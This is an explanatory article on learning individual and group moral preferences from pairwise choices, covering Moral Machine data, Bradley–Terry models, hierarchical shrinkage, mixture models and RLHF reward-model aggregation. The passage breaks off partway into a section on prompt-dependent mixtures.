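# Learning individual and group-averaged moral preferences from human feedback

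## What does it mean for an AI system to hold a person's or a group's moral preferences?

Preference learning is a branch of machine learning that estimates what people want from the choices they make. On moral questions, it lets an AI system predict which of two actions a person would judge better, or which one a group would favour on the whole. Researchers have tried it on the allocation of donor kidneys, the distribution of donated food, accidents involving driverless cars and the replies of chatbots. They use it because there is no set of rules for such cases that everyone accepts, but most people can pick which of two outcomes they find less bad.

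In this field, a moral preference is a person's tendency to judge one option morally better than another, as shown by their answers. A system "holds" the preference when it stores numbers it can use to predict those answers. It need not share the person's reasons or have any of its own. A group's preferences are harder to represent because its members disagree. The stored numbers might describe an average member or the whole spread of views, and the two can lead to different decisions. Whether averaging erases the views of individuals and minorities depends a good deal on which numbers the system stores and how it combines them.

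### From a dilemma to numbers

Much of the research draws on the Moral Machine, a website that a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology opened in June 2016. It shows visitors a driverless car whose brakes have failed and asks what the car should do. *SimBench* (2025), a benchmark of how well language models simulate human behaviour, reproduces one such dilemma in words. If the car stays on course, it kills a woman, a boy and a girl on a pedestrian crossing. If it swerves into a concrete barrier, it kills its passengers: a woman, an elderly man and an elderly woman. The visitor picks one outcome, so each dilemma is a pairwise comparison, a question that asks which of two options is better.

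To a computer each option is a list of numbers, its feature vector. Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, described an option by the people it would spare. They first counted characters of each type, then converted the counts into 18 more abstract features such as "young", "old" or "doctor". With only six features, the dilemma looks like this:

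| Feature of those spared | Swerve | Stay | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 2 | 0 | +2 |
| Elderly people | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| Female | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Male | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Pedestrians | 3 | 0 | +3 |
| Passengers | 0 | 3 | −3 |

Preference weights determine how much each feature adds to an option's score. The score is linear, meaning that it is the sum of the features, each multiplied by its weight. Suppose a visitor gives a weight of 0.7 to each child spared, 0.1 to each elderly person, 0.1 to each pedestrian and 0 to every other feature. Swerving then scores 2 × 0.7 + 3 × 0.1 = 1.7 and staying scores 2 × 0.1 = 0.2, a gap of 1.5.

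People are not perfectly consistent, so a choice model turns the gap into a probability. The Bradley–Terry model does this with the logistic curve:

P(swerve) = 1 / (1 + e^(−gap)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−1.5)) ≈ 0.82

The Thurstone–Mosteller model uses the normal (bell-shaped) curve instead. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) chose it for their Moral Machine work in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*. It assumes that the value a person places on each option varies randomly around the option's score. If each value has a variance of one half, the difference between the two values has a variance of one, and the probability is the area under the standard normal curve up to the gap between the scores. For a gap of 1.5, that is about 0.93. The logistic model gives 82% for the same gap, mainly because the two models use different units. A gap of about 0.91 in the normal model also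 gives 82%, so when researchers fit both models to the same answers, the normal model has smaller weights.

Both models use only the gap between scores, so adding ten points to every score would change no prediction. This limits what can be learned from an answer. The two gender rows in the table cancel, so this visitor's answer gives no information about gender. It gives some information about children and pedestrians, but the two effects are mixed together, and only further dilemmas can separate them.

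The linear score is also an assumption, under which a third child adds exactly as much to the score as the first. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) note in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* that a designer can represent more complicated preferences by adding features, but the designer has to think of those features. The 23 features that Noothigattu and colleagues used include none for whether the car stays or swerves, so their models could not directly represent a visitor who always lets the car go straight.

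### The same comparisons in chatbot training

Chatbot developers collect the same kind of data. In an example from Liu, Shi and Sun's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), someone asks who the South African president is. The person prefers a reply that names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that its information may be out of date over one that says "Jacob Zuma". A language model converts each reply into a feature vector, a long list of numbers (4,096 for LLaMA 7B). A reward model, trained on many such judgments, weights these numbers to score each reply, usually with the Bradley–Terry formula. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains the chatbot to produce replies that score highly, with a penalty for straying too far from its earlier behaviour. Developers usually fit a single reward model to all the annotators. Halpern, Micha and colleagues, in *AI Alignment From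 Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), object that this treats annotators as interchangeable and their conflicts as noise around one shared truth. Where annotators really disagree, the training works as a voting rule close to the Borda count.

### Three ways to store what the system has learned

Suppose three people must each choose between sparing a child and sparing an elderly person, with everything else equal. A single weight describes each person's preference, and it is positive if they favour the child and negative if they favour the elderly person.

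| Person | Weight | Chance of choosing the child |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | +2 | 88% |
| Ben | +1 | 73% |
| Chloe | −4 | 2% |

A pooled model fits one set of weights to everyone's answers without recording who gave which. If the three answer equally often, about 54% of their answers favour the child, and the pooled weight is roughly +0.17. This weight predicts the overall share of answers correctly but predicts Chloe's answers very poorly. A population in which everyone was close to indifferent could also produce a weight of +0.17, so a pooled model cannot distinguish people who disagree with each other from people who have no strong preference.

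Pooling people's answers is still common. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) fits one Bradley–Terry model with 24 weights to each country's Moral Machine answers, then treats the country as a single voter. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) grades language models by their distance from a single vector of nine numbers for humans worldwide.

At the other extreme, a system can keep a separate model for each person. It would store +2, +1 and −4, and it could represent any disagreement if it had enough answers, but getting enough is difficult. Noothigattu and colleagues fitted individual models for 1.3 million Moral Machine visitors who had supplied about 14 comparisons each, fewer than the number of weights to estimate. In their tests on artificial data with ten features, models built from 30 comparisons per person led to the right group decision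 84.3% of the time, and models built from 100 did so 92.4% of the time. With twenty features, the figure for 30 comparisons dropped to 74.6%. Separate models also fail when a person's answers are completely consistent. If Chloe chooses the elderly person every time, the weight that fits her answers best is minus infinity. Three separate models also provide no information about a fourth person who has not answered yet.

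The hierarchical model lies between these. Each person's weights come from a distribution belonging to their group, and the system learns the weights and the distribution together. Kim and colleagues used a normal distribution with a group mean and a spread. Such a model can make a tentative prediction about a newcomer, and it pulls the estimates for a person with few answers towards the group mean (called shrinkage). They tested it on samples of 4 to 128 visitors, training on each person's first eight answers and predicting the next five. The hierarchical model's predictions improved as the samples grew, while those of separate models did not, because a separate model learns only from one person's answers.

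However, a normal distribution fits Ana, Ben and Chloe poorly because its single peak is near −0.3, where none of the three is. A mixture model treats the population as several types, each with its own preferences and share of the population. Here it might store one type at about +1.5 with two-thirds of the population and another at −4 with one-third. This preserves Chloe's view, but the simplest mixture model loses the difference between Ana and Ben because it gives everyone of a type the same weights.

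### Averaging weights, averaging scores and counting votes

A system that has stored three people's preferences may still have to reach one decision, because a car cannot both stay and swerve. Averaging the weights gives (2 + 1 − 4) / 3, or about −0.33, so the car spares the elderly person. Counting votes instead favors the child two to one.

Averaging the scores that each person's model assigns to the options always agrees with averaging the weights when the scores are linear and the features are shared, as Wojtowicz and colleagues set out. The two methods can differ when scores are not linear. Suppose a man gives a score of 1 to sparing any number of adults, a woman gives the square of the number, and both give 4 to sparing a certain child. Each person's score for sparing adults is the number of adults raised to a power, which is 0 for him and 2 for her. Averaging the powers gives 1, so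 sparing three adults scores 3, less than sparing the child. Averaging the scores instead gives (1 + 9) / 2 = 5, more than sparing the child. Reward models built from neural networks are also not linear in their internal parameters, so the distinction matters for them in practice.

The pooled model depends on another quantity, the share of answers favouring each option. With the numbers above, it gives the same result as the vote. If Ana and Ben favoured the child only weakly, at +0.5 each, just 42% of the pooled answers would favour the child, even though two of the three people still did.

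Averaging lets Chloe's −4 outweigh two other people because it treats the size of a weight as a measure of how much she cares, but the data only show how consistently she chooses. Someone who applies a blunt rule without hesitation will get large weights, and someone who agonises over every case will get small ones. Noothigattu and colleagues make a similar point about a parallel study of kidney allocation, where people preferring a young patient to an old one with probability 0.9 would not mean that society values the young patient nine times as much. Counting votes avoids the problem by ignoring the strength of preferences, but it lets a nearly indifferent majority override a minority with a great deal at stake. Wojtowicz and colleagues proved that a vote-like rule can lose almost all the achievable welfare in such a case, though they did not find that pattern in their four datasets, which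 covered kidneys, food donations, chatbot replies and the Moral Machine.

Noothigattu and colleagues wanted their summary to match the average of everyone's predicted choices. They found no straightforward way to compute that, so they averaged the weights instead. They checked this method against a vote among choices sampled from the individual models. Over 3,000 test dilemmas, the two methods picked the same winner 98.2% of the time with two options and 95.1% with ten. This agreement is reassuring about the typical dilemma, but it does not show whether the same visitors lost every time. Both methods also used the same individual models, so the comparison could not reveal any errors that came from fitting each model to 14 answers.

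### Two kinds of minority

Chloe is in a minority because of what she prefers. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) use the word in this sense in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, where a minority is a group of less than half the population whose members all have the same preferences, which differ from the majority's. They need not have anything else in common. A social group is a set of people who share an outward trait such as country, age, gender or politics, and members of a small one may agree with the majority on every question they answer for the system.

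A minority moral view can be spread evenly across social groups. If 30% of the young and 30% of the old share Chloe's view, the two age groups have identical averages. An auditor who compares those averages will find no disagreement, even though 30% of the population dissents. Checking that every social group is fairly represented is worthwhile, but it does not protect this kind of minority.

### The Moral Machine data and their limits

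The full dataset reported in *The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) contains 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Each session has 13 dilemmas, and each outcome spares one group of one to five characters and kills another. The 20 character types include a baby in a stroller, a homeless person, a male executive, a criminal and a cat. One dilemma in each session is entirely random, and the other 12 include two on each of six dimensions: gender, age, fitness, social status, species and number of lives. The site also randomly varies who dies if the car does nothing, whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally.

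This design is much better for estimating worldwide averages than individual preferences. A visitor who completes one session sees two dilemmas designed to test age, and other features vary at the same time. Visitors also selected themselves. Most of those who filled in the optional survey were men, most had been to college, and most were in their twenties or thirties. When Awad and colleagues reweighted the American respondents to match census figures, the effects kept their direction and order, except for the small effect for passengers versus pedestrians. Reweighting corrects for age, gender, income and education, but not for whatever makes a person visit such a website.

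People also disagree about which features should count at all. Many think a car should take no account of gender or status, and the site has no button for that view. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, surveyed British and American participants and gave some of them a third option, to treat both groups equally. Among participants who had to choose between men and women, 87.7% saved the women, but 97.9% of those offered the third option took it. In a reply, Awad and colleagues objected that the word "kill" appeared in the first two options but not the third, and that more neutral wording in a second study had cut support for equality by at least 16 percentage points on half of the questions. They also had data from 585,531 visitors who had set a slider for each factor, with equality at the midpoint. Equality was the most common setting for gender and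 fitness but not for age, where most visitors still favoured the young. However, the sliders started from each visitor's own earlier answers, which may have nudged people towards those answers.

Awad and colleagues add that a visitor who thinks age should not count can ignore it when answering, and the estimated weight on age will be near zero. This is true, but the weight will also be near zero for a visitor who has no opinion about age, so the system stores the same number for a firm principle and for indifference.

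## How does an answer change what the system believes about a person and about their group?

A weight near zero can also mean that the system has too few answers to estimate anything better. A visitor who finishes one Moral Machine session has judged 13 dilemmas, but a model with 18 features has to estimate 18 weights for that visitor. The hierarchical model of Kim and colleagues makes up for the shortage with other people's answers. Each answer then changes the estimated weights of the person who gave it, the estimated mean of the group and, through that mean, the estimated weights of everyone else in the group.

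### From one answer to 18 weights

Kim and colleagues describe each outcome with a list of 24 counts. Most of these count the 20 character types, and the rest record circumstances, such as how many of those spared were crossing on a red light. A matrix of ones and zeros, with a row for each feature and a column for each count, converts the counts into features. The column for a female doctor has ones in the "female" and "doctor" rows, so sparing her adds one to both features. An answer about her therefore also changes the system's predictions about male doctors. For the same reason, the model cannot represent a visitor who favours female doctors but has no general preference for women or for doctors.

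In symbols, the normal distribution that links each person's weights to their group is:

w_i ~ Normal(w_g, Σ_g)

Here w_i is the list of person i's 18 weights, w_g is the list of the group's mean weights, and the covariance matrix Σ_g describes how members of the group differ. A group could be a country, a culture or a region. Until someone answers a question, the best estimate of their weights is the group mean.

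Suppose one of the weights measures how strongly people favour a child over an elderly person, and in some group it has a mean of +1.0 and a variance of 0.5. A new member faces a dilemma between one child and one elderly person. For each weight she might have, Bayes' rule multiplies how common that weight is in the group by the probability that someone with that weight would give her answer. If she spares the child, the estimate of her weight rises from 1.0 to about 1.13. If she spares the elderly person, it falls to about 0.68. The second answer moves the estimate about two and a half times as far because most members of this group would not have given it.

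Through the covariance matrix, an answer about one feature also changes the estimates for features the person has not been tested on. The matrix's diagonal holds the variance of each weight within the group, which is large where members disagree. The other entries show which weights vary together. Kim and colleagues expect a culture that highly values infants to value pregnancy highly too. Suppose that both weights have a variance of 0.5 and that their covariance is 0.4. If a person's answers about infants lower the estimate of that weight by 0.5, the estimate for pregnancy falls by 0.5 × 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.4, although the person has never seen a dilemma involving a pregnant woman. The system needs far fewer questions when the person follows the group's pattern, but if they care little about infants and a great deal about pregnant women, it will be wrong about pregnancy until they answer a question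 on it.

In practice the system does not know the group mean or the covariance matrix in advance, so it estimates them together with the individual weights:

P(all w_i, w_g, Σ_g | answers) ∝ P(answers | all w_i) × P(all w_i | w_g, Σ_g) × P(w_g) × P(Σ_g)

The left-hand side is the joint posterior, the probability of every possible combination of weights given the answers. On the right, the first factor measures how well the individual weights predict the answers, and the second measures how well they fit the group. The last two are priors, which describe the group before any data come in. Kim and colleagues used a standard prior for the covariance matrix that mildly favours weak correlations. They used a normal distribution around zero for the group mean, with the same covariance matrix as the members. This is equivalent to adding a member whose weights are all zero. The extra member hardly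 matters among 99 people, but in a sample of four it pulls the mean at least a fifth of the way towards indifference.

They illustrated the model with 1,287 answers from 99 visitors from Denmark. From these, it estimated 1,782 individual weights, 18 group means and 171 variances and covariances, or about three unknowns for every two answers. This is possible only because the model assumes that the individual weights follow a shared normal distribution, so the results depend heavily on how well that distribution describes the group.

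### What Kim and colleagues tested

For the main test they took 10,000 random visitors who had completed at least one session and kept the first 13 answers of each, 130,000 in all. From these they drew their samples of 4 to 128 people, with eight answers each for training and five for testing. Three simpler models served as benchmarks:

| Model | Weights apply to | Own weights for each person | Learns a group distribution |
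|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled, by character | 24 character types and circumstances | No | No |
| Pooled, by feature | 18 features | No | No |
| Separate | 18 features | Yes | No |
| Hierarchical | 18 features | Yes | Yes, with covariances |

Kim and colleagues plot the models' accuracies but do not list them. They attribute the gap between the two pooled models to replacing characters with features, the gap between the pooled feature model and the hierarchical model to letting people differ, and the gap between the separate models and the hierarchical model to using information about the group. The last two attributions are a little too strong, because only the hierarchical model learns covariances, which may also contribute to both gaps. Separating these effects would have required a hierarchical model without covariances.

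The test also provides little evidence about real groups, because Kim and colleagues treated each sample as a single group, whichever countries its members came from. The gain over separate models suggests that visitors to the site have enough in common for strangers' answers to be useful. It does not show that Danes differ from other visitors, or that it makes sense to group people by country. Testing that would require predicting people's answers from those of their compatriots, then from those of equally many random strangers, and comparing the results.

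Average accuracy can also hide the people whose answers the model predicts badly. If 90% of a sample hold the common view, a model that predicts 80% of their answers and 40% of the dissenters' answers correctly still has an average accuracy of 76%.

As a further check, Kim and colleagues examined how long 1,727 American visitors took to make 22,451 decisions. Visitors answered faster when the model predicted their choice with more certainty, as expected if the scores reflect how hard a dilemma is. The researchers suggest that the model could eventually learn from response times too, since a quick answer may indicate a wide gap between the options. The pattern is weaker evidence for the individual weights, because a dilemma that is hard for the average visitor would slow most people down anyway.

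### A dissenter who has answered little

The group distribution fills in missing answers, but it also overrides some of the answers a person has given. For a single weight, the rule is:

estimate = k × own estimate + (1 − k) × group mean

k = in-group variance / (in-group variance + sampling variance)

A person's own estimate is the weight that best fits their answers when the system ignores everyone else's. Its sampling variance measures how far it is likely to be from the true weight by chance, and falls as the person answers more questions. *Shrinkage Estimation in Multilevel Normal Models* (Morris and Lysy, 2012) traces the theory back to a proof that the statistician Charles Stein published in the 1950s. The formula is exact for normally distributed measurements and approximate for choices between two options. With several features, the variances become matrices, but the combined estimate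 is still a weighted average of the person's own data and the population mean. *Tabular Foundation Models for Discrete Choice Estimation* (2026) describes this for consumers' purchases.

The same group has a mean weight of +1.0 and an in-group variance of 0.5. One member's own answers suggest a weight of −0.5, which favors saving the elderly person. If the sampling variance is 1.0, k is one-third and the estimate is ⅓ × (−0.5) + ⅔ × 1.0 = +0.5. The system therefore predicts that he will side with the group, contrary to his own answers. The table shows how the estimate changes if he keeps answering and his answers still suggest a weight of −0.5.

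| Plain dilemmas answered (approx.) | Sampling variance | k | Estimate | Predicted chance of choosing the child |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.0 | 0.33 | +0.50 | 62% |
| 17 | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.00 | 50% |
| 21 | 0.2 | 0.71 | −0.07 | 48% |
| 43 | 0.1 | 0.83 | −0.25 | 44% |

The first column is a rough conversion. A person with a weight of −0.5 chooses the child 38% of the time, so each plain dilemma adds about 0.38 × 0.62 ≈ 0.235 to the reciprocal of the sampling variance. By this estimate, he must answer about 17 dilemmas before the system stops predicting that he shares the group's view. At two age dilemmas per Moral Machine session, that takes about nine sessions, or fewer if his answers to the other dilemmas also reveal something about his view on age. Even after 43 dilemmas, the prediction is still noticeably above 38%.

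The system's estimate is sound if the normal distribution is right. Among people whose first four or so answers suggest a weight of −0.5, the average weight is about +0.5, because most of them are ordinary members of the group who happened to give odd answers. The system cannot distinguish a true dissenter from the rest until he answers more questions. Until then, it treats him as typical of people who gave similar answers, and he bears the consequences if that is wrong.

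How much he loses depends on the measure. Suppose his true weight is −0.5, a typical member's is +1.0, and each has answered enough questions to give a sampling variance of 1.0.

| | Typical member | Dissenter |
|---|---|---|
| Expected squared error, own answers only | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Expected squared error, with shrinkage | 0.11 | 1.11 |
| Chance of predicting the right side, own answers only | 84% | 69% |
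| Chance of predicting the right side, with shrinkage | 99.9% | 7% |

Shrinkage cuts the expected squared error, averaged over the whole group, from 1.00 to 0.33. It raises the dissenter's own error by only a ninth. For a moral choice between two options, however, what matters is which one he prefers, and the system now gets that right 7% of the time instead of 69%.

Statisticians have long known that some individuals lose in this way. Bradley Efron's *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* includes a simulation with ten true values, nine of them between −0.81 and 1.89 and the last at 4.00. Shrinkage reduced the total squared error from 10.12 to 8.13 and improved the estimates of all nine ordinary values, but it nearly doubled the error for the value at 4.00, from 1.08 to 2.04. Morris and Lysy explain that Stein's result guarantees a smaller total error, whatever the true values are,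 by trading larger errors on some cases for smaller ones on others. A hierarchical model can also reduce the expected error for each member, but only on average over the weights that member might have.

Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, applied the same formula to real people, using 1,394 participants in PRISM, a dataset in which people from many countries rate chatbot replies from 0 to 100. A shared reward model scored each reply. Because some people rate generously and others use only part of the scale, Raj estimated how each person converts these scores into ratings. On ratings held back for testing, the typical error was 25.52 points with one conversion for everyone, 23.73 with each person's own conversion, and 23.33 with shrinkage. Shrinkage gave a lower error than the person's own conversion for 77.3% of people. Compared with the single conversion, it lowered the error for 71.9% and raised it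 for 28.1%.

With about three ratings per person, shrinkage did worse than the single conversion, but it did better with five or more. Conversions fitted to each person alone needed 20 ratings per person to match the single conversion. Shrinkage changes the estimates most for people with few ratings, and Raj notes that this could mostly affect underrepresented populations if most of those people belong to them. When a policy decision depends on the rare people who really are extreme, Raj recommends a separate check on minority raters. These results concern how people use a rating scale, and the correction did not change the predicted winner of any pair of replies. The experiment therefore supports the formula but does not show that it can recover a dissenting preference.

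One remedy is to limit how far shrinkage can move an estimate. Efron describes an estimator that follows the shrinkage formula but never moves more than a set number of standard errors (square roots of the sampling variance) from a person's own data. His example uses the batting averages of 18 baseball players early in the 1970 season. Roberto Clemente had hit .400, shrinkage predicted .294 for the rest of the season, and a cap of one standard error raised the prediction to .334. He went on to hit .346. In that example, the cap loses only about 10% of shrinkage's overall advantage. The cap protects people whose own data already show clearly that they are unusual, but a one-standard-error cap would not help the dissenter with four answers, because his standard error is 1.0 and shrinkage has moved his estimate by exactly 1.0.

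*Tabular Foundation Models for Discrete Choice Estimation* argues that every method of estimating individual preferences from sparse data pulls estimates towards something shared, so switching methods does not avoid the problem. A designer can, however, choose the target. If the system had placed the same man in a group with a mean of −1.0, his four answers would have given an estimate of about −0.83 instead of +0.5. With so few answers, the choice of group affects the estimate more than his answers do. This is one reason to consider mixture models, which offer several centres instead of one.

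### How the group's mean and spread move

The example so far held the group mean fixed at +1.0. Suppose instead that the system estimated the mean from 20 members, each with a sampling variance of 1.0, and that the dissenter is the 21st. His answers lower the mean by 1.5 / 21, to about +0.93, and his own estimate becomes +0.45. Every other member's estimate also falls by about 0.05, even though they gave no new answers. In Efron's baseball example, Clemente's good start likewise raises the forecast for Thurman Munson, a weaker hitter whose performance is unrelated to Clemente's.

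A dissenter influences the group in this way, but only slightly. If a third of the members shared his view, the mean would lie between the two camps, and the system would pull its estimates for both camps towards that mean.

An answer also changes the estimated in-group variance, which may matter more than the mean because it controls how strongly the system shrinks everyone's estimate toward that mean. A common method measures how much the members' own estimates vary and subtracts the variation that chance alone would produce. With few answers per person, the two quantities can be almost equal, and if the difference is negative, the variance is usually set to zero. Then k is zero for every member, and the system assigns them all the group mean. Morris and Lysy warn that a related method, which picks the single most likely value of the variance, also often gives zero, and that treating this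 as certain is "a gross overstatement". A variance estimate that is too low but above zero can also change a person's estimate substantially. For the dissenter with 21 answers, an in-group variance of 0.1 instead of 0.5 moves the estimate from −0.07 back to +0.5.

The joint posterior that Kim and colleagues use is safer because it keeps a range of possible covariance matrices and weights each by how well it fits the answers. But when data are scarce, the answers rule out few of these matrices, so the prior largely determines how much disagreement the system predicts.

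### When some members answer far more than others

A pooled model gives every answer equal influence, so a person who answers a hundred times as often counts a hundred times as much. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) fit a model of chatbot preferences, with shared and personal weights, to pooled data from all users. They acknowledge that "users contribute in proportion to their data".

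A hierarchical model limits how much one person's answers can change the estimate for their group. *Restricted likelihood representation and decision-theoretic aspects of meta-analysis* (2013) gives the corresponding rule for combining studies. The best estimate of the common mean weights each study by 1 / (variance between studies + the study's own sampling variance). If we replace studies with people, a person's sampling variance shrinks as they give more answers, and their weight rises toward a limit of 1 / (variance between people in the group). The limit exists because all of those answers describe only one member of the group.

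Imagine ten people. Nine have a weight of +1.0 and answer 10 plain dilemmas each, and the tenth has a weight of −1.0 and answers 1,000. With an in-group variance of 0.5, the three ways of averaging give:

| Method | Influence of the heavy answerer | Group weight |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled model | 92% | −0.81 |
| Hierarchical model | 18% | +0.64 |
| Equal influence for each person | 10% | +0.80 |

The pooled model reverses the group's preference because one member answered more questions. The hierarchical model does not, but it still gives that member about twice the influence of anyone else. If people who answer many questions hold the same views on average as people who answer few, the extra influence is harmless and makes the estimate more precise. If their views differ, it biases the group mean towards those who answer more. *Estimands in cluster-randomized trials* describes a similar bias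 in medical trials that assign whole clusters of participants to a treatment. The usual models weight clusters by their precision, and the result can be wrong when a cluster's size is related to the outcome. The bias in the hierarchical model fades once everyone has answered many questions, because each member's influence then approaches the same limit.

Kim and colleagues' test could not reveal this bias because every person in it gave exactly eight training answers, and the sample excluded visitors who quit before finishing a session. In Raj's data, by contrast, people gave between 6 and 144 ratings each. If members of a minority tend to answer less, a hierarchical model gives them less influence on the group mean and also pulls their own estimates more strongly towards it.

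## What do mixture models assume about how moral preferences are distributed?

A finite mixture model replaces the hierarchical model's single group mean with K preference types and assumes that each person belongs to exactly one. The data don't include each person's type, so the system has to infer the types from people's answers.

In symbols, the probability of one person's answers is:

P(answers) = π₁ × P(answers | w₁) + … + π_K × P(answers | w_K)

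Here π₁ is type 1's share of the population and w₁ is its list of preference weights. Within each type, a choice model such as Bradley–Terry gives the probability of each answer, and the system multiplies these probabilities together.

Suppose that 80% of a population have a weight of +2 on sparing a child rather than an elderly person, and the other 20% have a weight of −2. In a plain dilemma between one child and one elderly person, majority members spare the elderly person 12% of the time and minority members 88% of the time. Before a newcomer answers, the probability that she belongs to the minority type is 20%. If she spares the elderly person, Bayes' rule raises it to:

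0.2 × 0.88 / (0.2 × 0.88 + 0.8 × 0.12) ≈ 65%

A second answer of the same kind raises it to about 93%. The next table compares the mixture's predictions with those of a single normal distribution that has the same mean (+1.2) and variance (2.56).

| Times she has spared the elderly person | Probability of minority type | Chance of sparing the child next, mixture | Same chance, single normal |
|---|---|---|---|
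| 0 | 20% | 73% | 70% |
| 1 | 65% | 39% | 49% |
| 2 | 93% | 17% | 37% |

If she belongs to the minority, the true chance is 12%. The mixture's estimate gets close to this after two answers because there are only two possibilities to distinguish. It can get there this quickly only if the population actually consists of two types.

### One peak, several points or several peaks

The normal distribution in this example peaks at +1.2 and places 37% of people between −1 and +1, but nobody's preference is at +1.2 or in that range. If the two camps were equally large, the peak would be at zero, and the most typical person in the model would be indifferent. Li, Zhang and Bing (2026), in *Nonparametric Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Mixtures of Logistic Regressions*, warn that a normal distribution can be too restrictive when the population is lopsided or has several peaks, and that assuming the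 wrong shape can bias the estimates.

Tests on artificial data can miss this problem. Noothigattu and colleagues drew the weights of their artificial voters from one normal distribution, so the population contained no opposed camps. Averaging those weights led to the right group decision up to 93.9% of the time. The researchers suggested that a mixture of a few models might summarise voters more accurately than one average, but left open how to combine the models into a decision, since their fast method of finding a winner would no longer apply.

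Discrete types have the opposite weakness, because everyone of a type has exactly the same weights. A mixture of normals gives each type its own mean and spread. In the earlier example of the man with about four answers, shrinkage toward a group mean of +1.0 moved his estimate from −0.5 to +0.5. Suppose the population also has a second type, with a mean of −1.0 and the same variance, that makes up 20% of it. His answers raise the probability that he belongs to this smaller type from 20% to about 33%. Weighting his estimates under the two types (+0.5 and −0.83) by their probabilities gives about +0.06. If the types were equally large, it would be −0.38. The mixture therefore reduces the shift toward the majority's mean but doesn't eliminate it for people of a small type, because the types' shares of the population strongly affect the estimate when a person has given few answers.

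Li and colleagues do not assume a particular shape for the distribution. Their algorithm spreads many points over the space of possible weights, then alternates between moving the points and adjusting the share of the population at each, to make the observed answers as probable as possible. They prove that with enough points the fit approaches the best one available. They have to cap the size of the weights, which may otherwise grow without limit, as they do when a separate model is fitted to someone who always gives the same answer. The method does not require choosing K in advance. However, its main error bounds concern the predicted share of people who choose each option, and a distribution can predict those shares well even if its points do not match real groups of people.

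The distribution a designer picks also affects how much disagreement a simulated population contains. *PersonalLLM* (Zollo, Siah et al., 2025) simulates chatbot users by blending ten existing reward models in random proportions. When the parameter that controls these proportions is very small, the users form tight clusters around the ten models, and when it is large, they gather around a single peak. A method that personalises well for one population may do badly for the other.

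### Where the assumptions can fail

The simplest mixture model assumes that everyone of a given type has the same preferences. If people of the same type differ, the model either ignores the differences or adds types to separate people who agree about what is right and differ only in degree. A designer who mistakes these extra types for opposing moral outlooks will overestimate how divided people are.

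The model also assumes that a person keeps the same type from one question to the next. If one type favours children and passengers, and another favours elderly people and pedestrians, then someone who favours children and pedestrians fits neither. Each time she favours children, the model becomes more likely to predict, wrongly, that she also favours passengers. Adding types can help, but if people take sides independently on ten issues, covering every combination would take 2¹⁰ = 1,024 types.

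Multiplying the probabilities of a person's answers is valid only if the answers are independent given the person's type. If the newcomer recognises the second of two almost identical dilemmas and repeats her first answer, her second answer adds no information. The probability should then stay at 65%, but the model still raises it to 93%. Differences between people of the same type have a similar effect, because each person's own leaning affects all of her answers.

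The usual mixture model assumes that every type answers with the same amount of noise, so people who answer carelessly are assigned smaller weights. If half the population answers with twice as much noise as the rest, the fitted mixture may contain two types, one with weights half as large as the other's, even though the two halves agree on every moral question. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) estimates noise and preferences together, but it has to restrict the form of the noise because the answers alone can't separate the two.

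### Sorting people into types

The system has to estimate the types' weights and the people's memberships at the same time, and each depends on the other. The usual solution is the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm, which starts from a guess at each type's weights and share. In the expectation step, it calculates the probability that each person belongs to each type, as in the example of the newcomer. In the maximisation step, it refits each type's weights, counting each person's answers in proportion to those probabilities, and updates the shares to match. It repeats the two steps until the estimates barely change. The fit never gets worse from one round to the next, but the algorithm can settle on a poor solution, so analysts usually run it from several starting points.

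*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) uses a simpler version with hard assignment to learn several reward models from chatbot feedback. Each round assigns every user to the reward model that gives their answers the highest probability, then retrains each model on the answers of the users assigned to it. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024) also assigns each user to the best-fitting of K reward models.

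Hard assignment ignores uncertainty about which type each person belongs to, and both methods also ignore the types' shares of the population when choosing a type. If 100 people from the 80/20 population each answer one plain dilemma, about 27 spare the elderly person, and nine or ten of those 27 belong to the majority. Hard assignment puts all 27 in the minority type. Because they all gave the same answer, the type's new weight goes to minus infinity, and the estimated minority is both larger and more extreme than the real one. With eight answers each, fewer than 1% of people would be put in the wrong type, so hard assignment does little harm when people have answered enough dilemmas.

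Chakraborty and colleagues tested the algorithm on simulated users, with GPT-4 annotating according to a written preference for each group. Each of three datasets had 60 training users, 30 from each of two groups, and the algorithm fitted two reward models. After the fourth round, it had sorted every user correctly. This shows that the procedure can separate clear-cut preferences without knowing who holds them, but not that it can find a small minority, because the groups were equally large and the researchers had supplied the right K. They varied the ratio of the groups, up to ten to one, only when training a single reward model for everyone. At that ratio, 60 users would include only five or six from the minority.

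*Crowd-PrefRL* (2024) simulated 150 users giving feedback on a hopping robot, 110 with one goal and 40 with another. The method weights each user's feedback, and a mixture of normals fitted to those weights found both groups early in training. Later in training, the analysis no longer found a minority. The 40 users still had their own goal, but the robot had learned to satisfy everyone, so its behaviour no longer gave them a reason to disagree. A moral survey could miss a minority in the same way if few of its dilemmas involve the point in dispute.

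Some methods first fit a separate model to each person and then group the results. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) argues that this is unreliable when people have given little feedback, because the grouping inherits the errors of the separate models. Its method refines the groups and their reward models together, as EM does.

### Types that change with the question

Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, drop the assumption that a person keeps one type. Their model is a mixture of K Bradley–Terry models whose shares depend on the prompt, the text to which the chatbot replies:

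P(reply A beats reply B | prompt) = Σ_k π_k(prompt) × P_k(reply A beats reply B | prompt)

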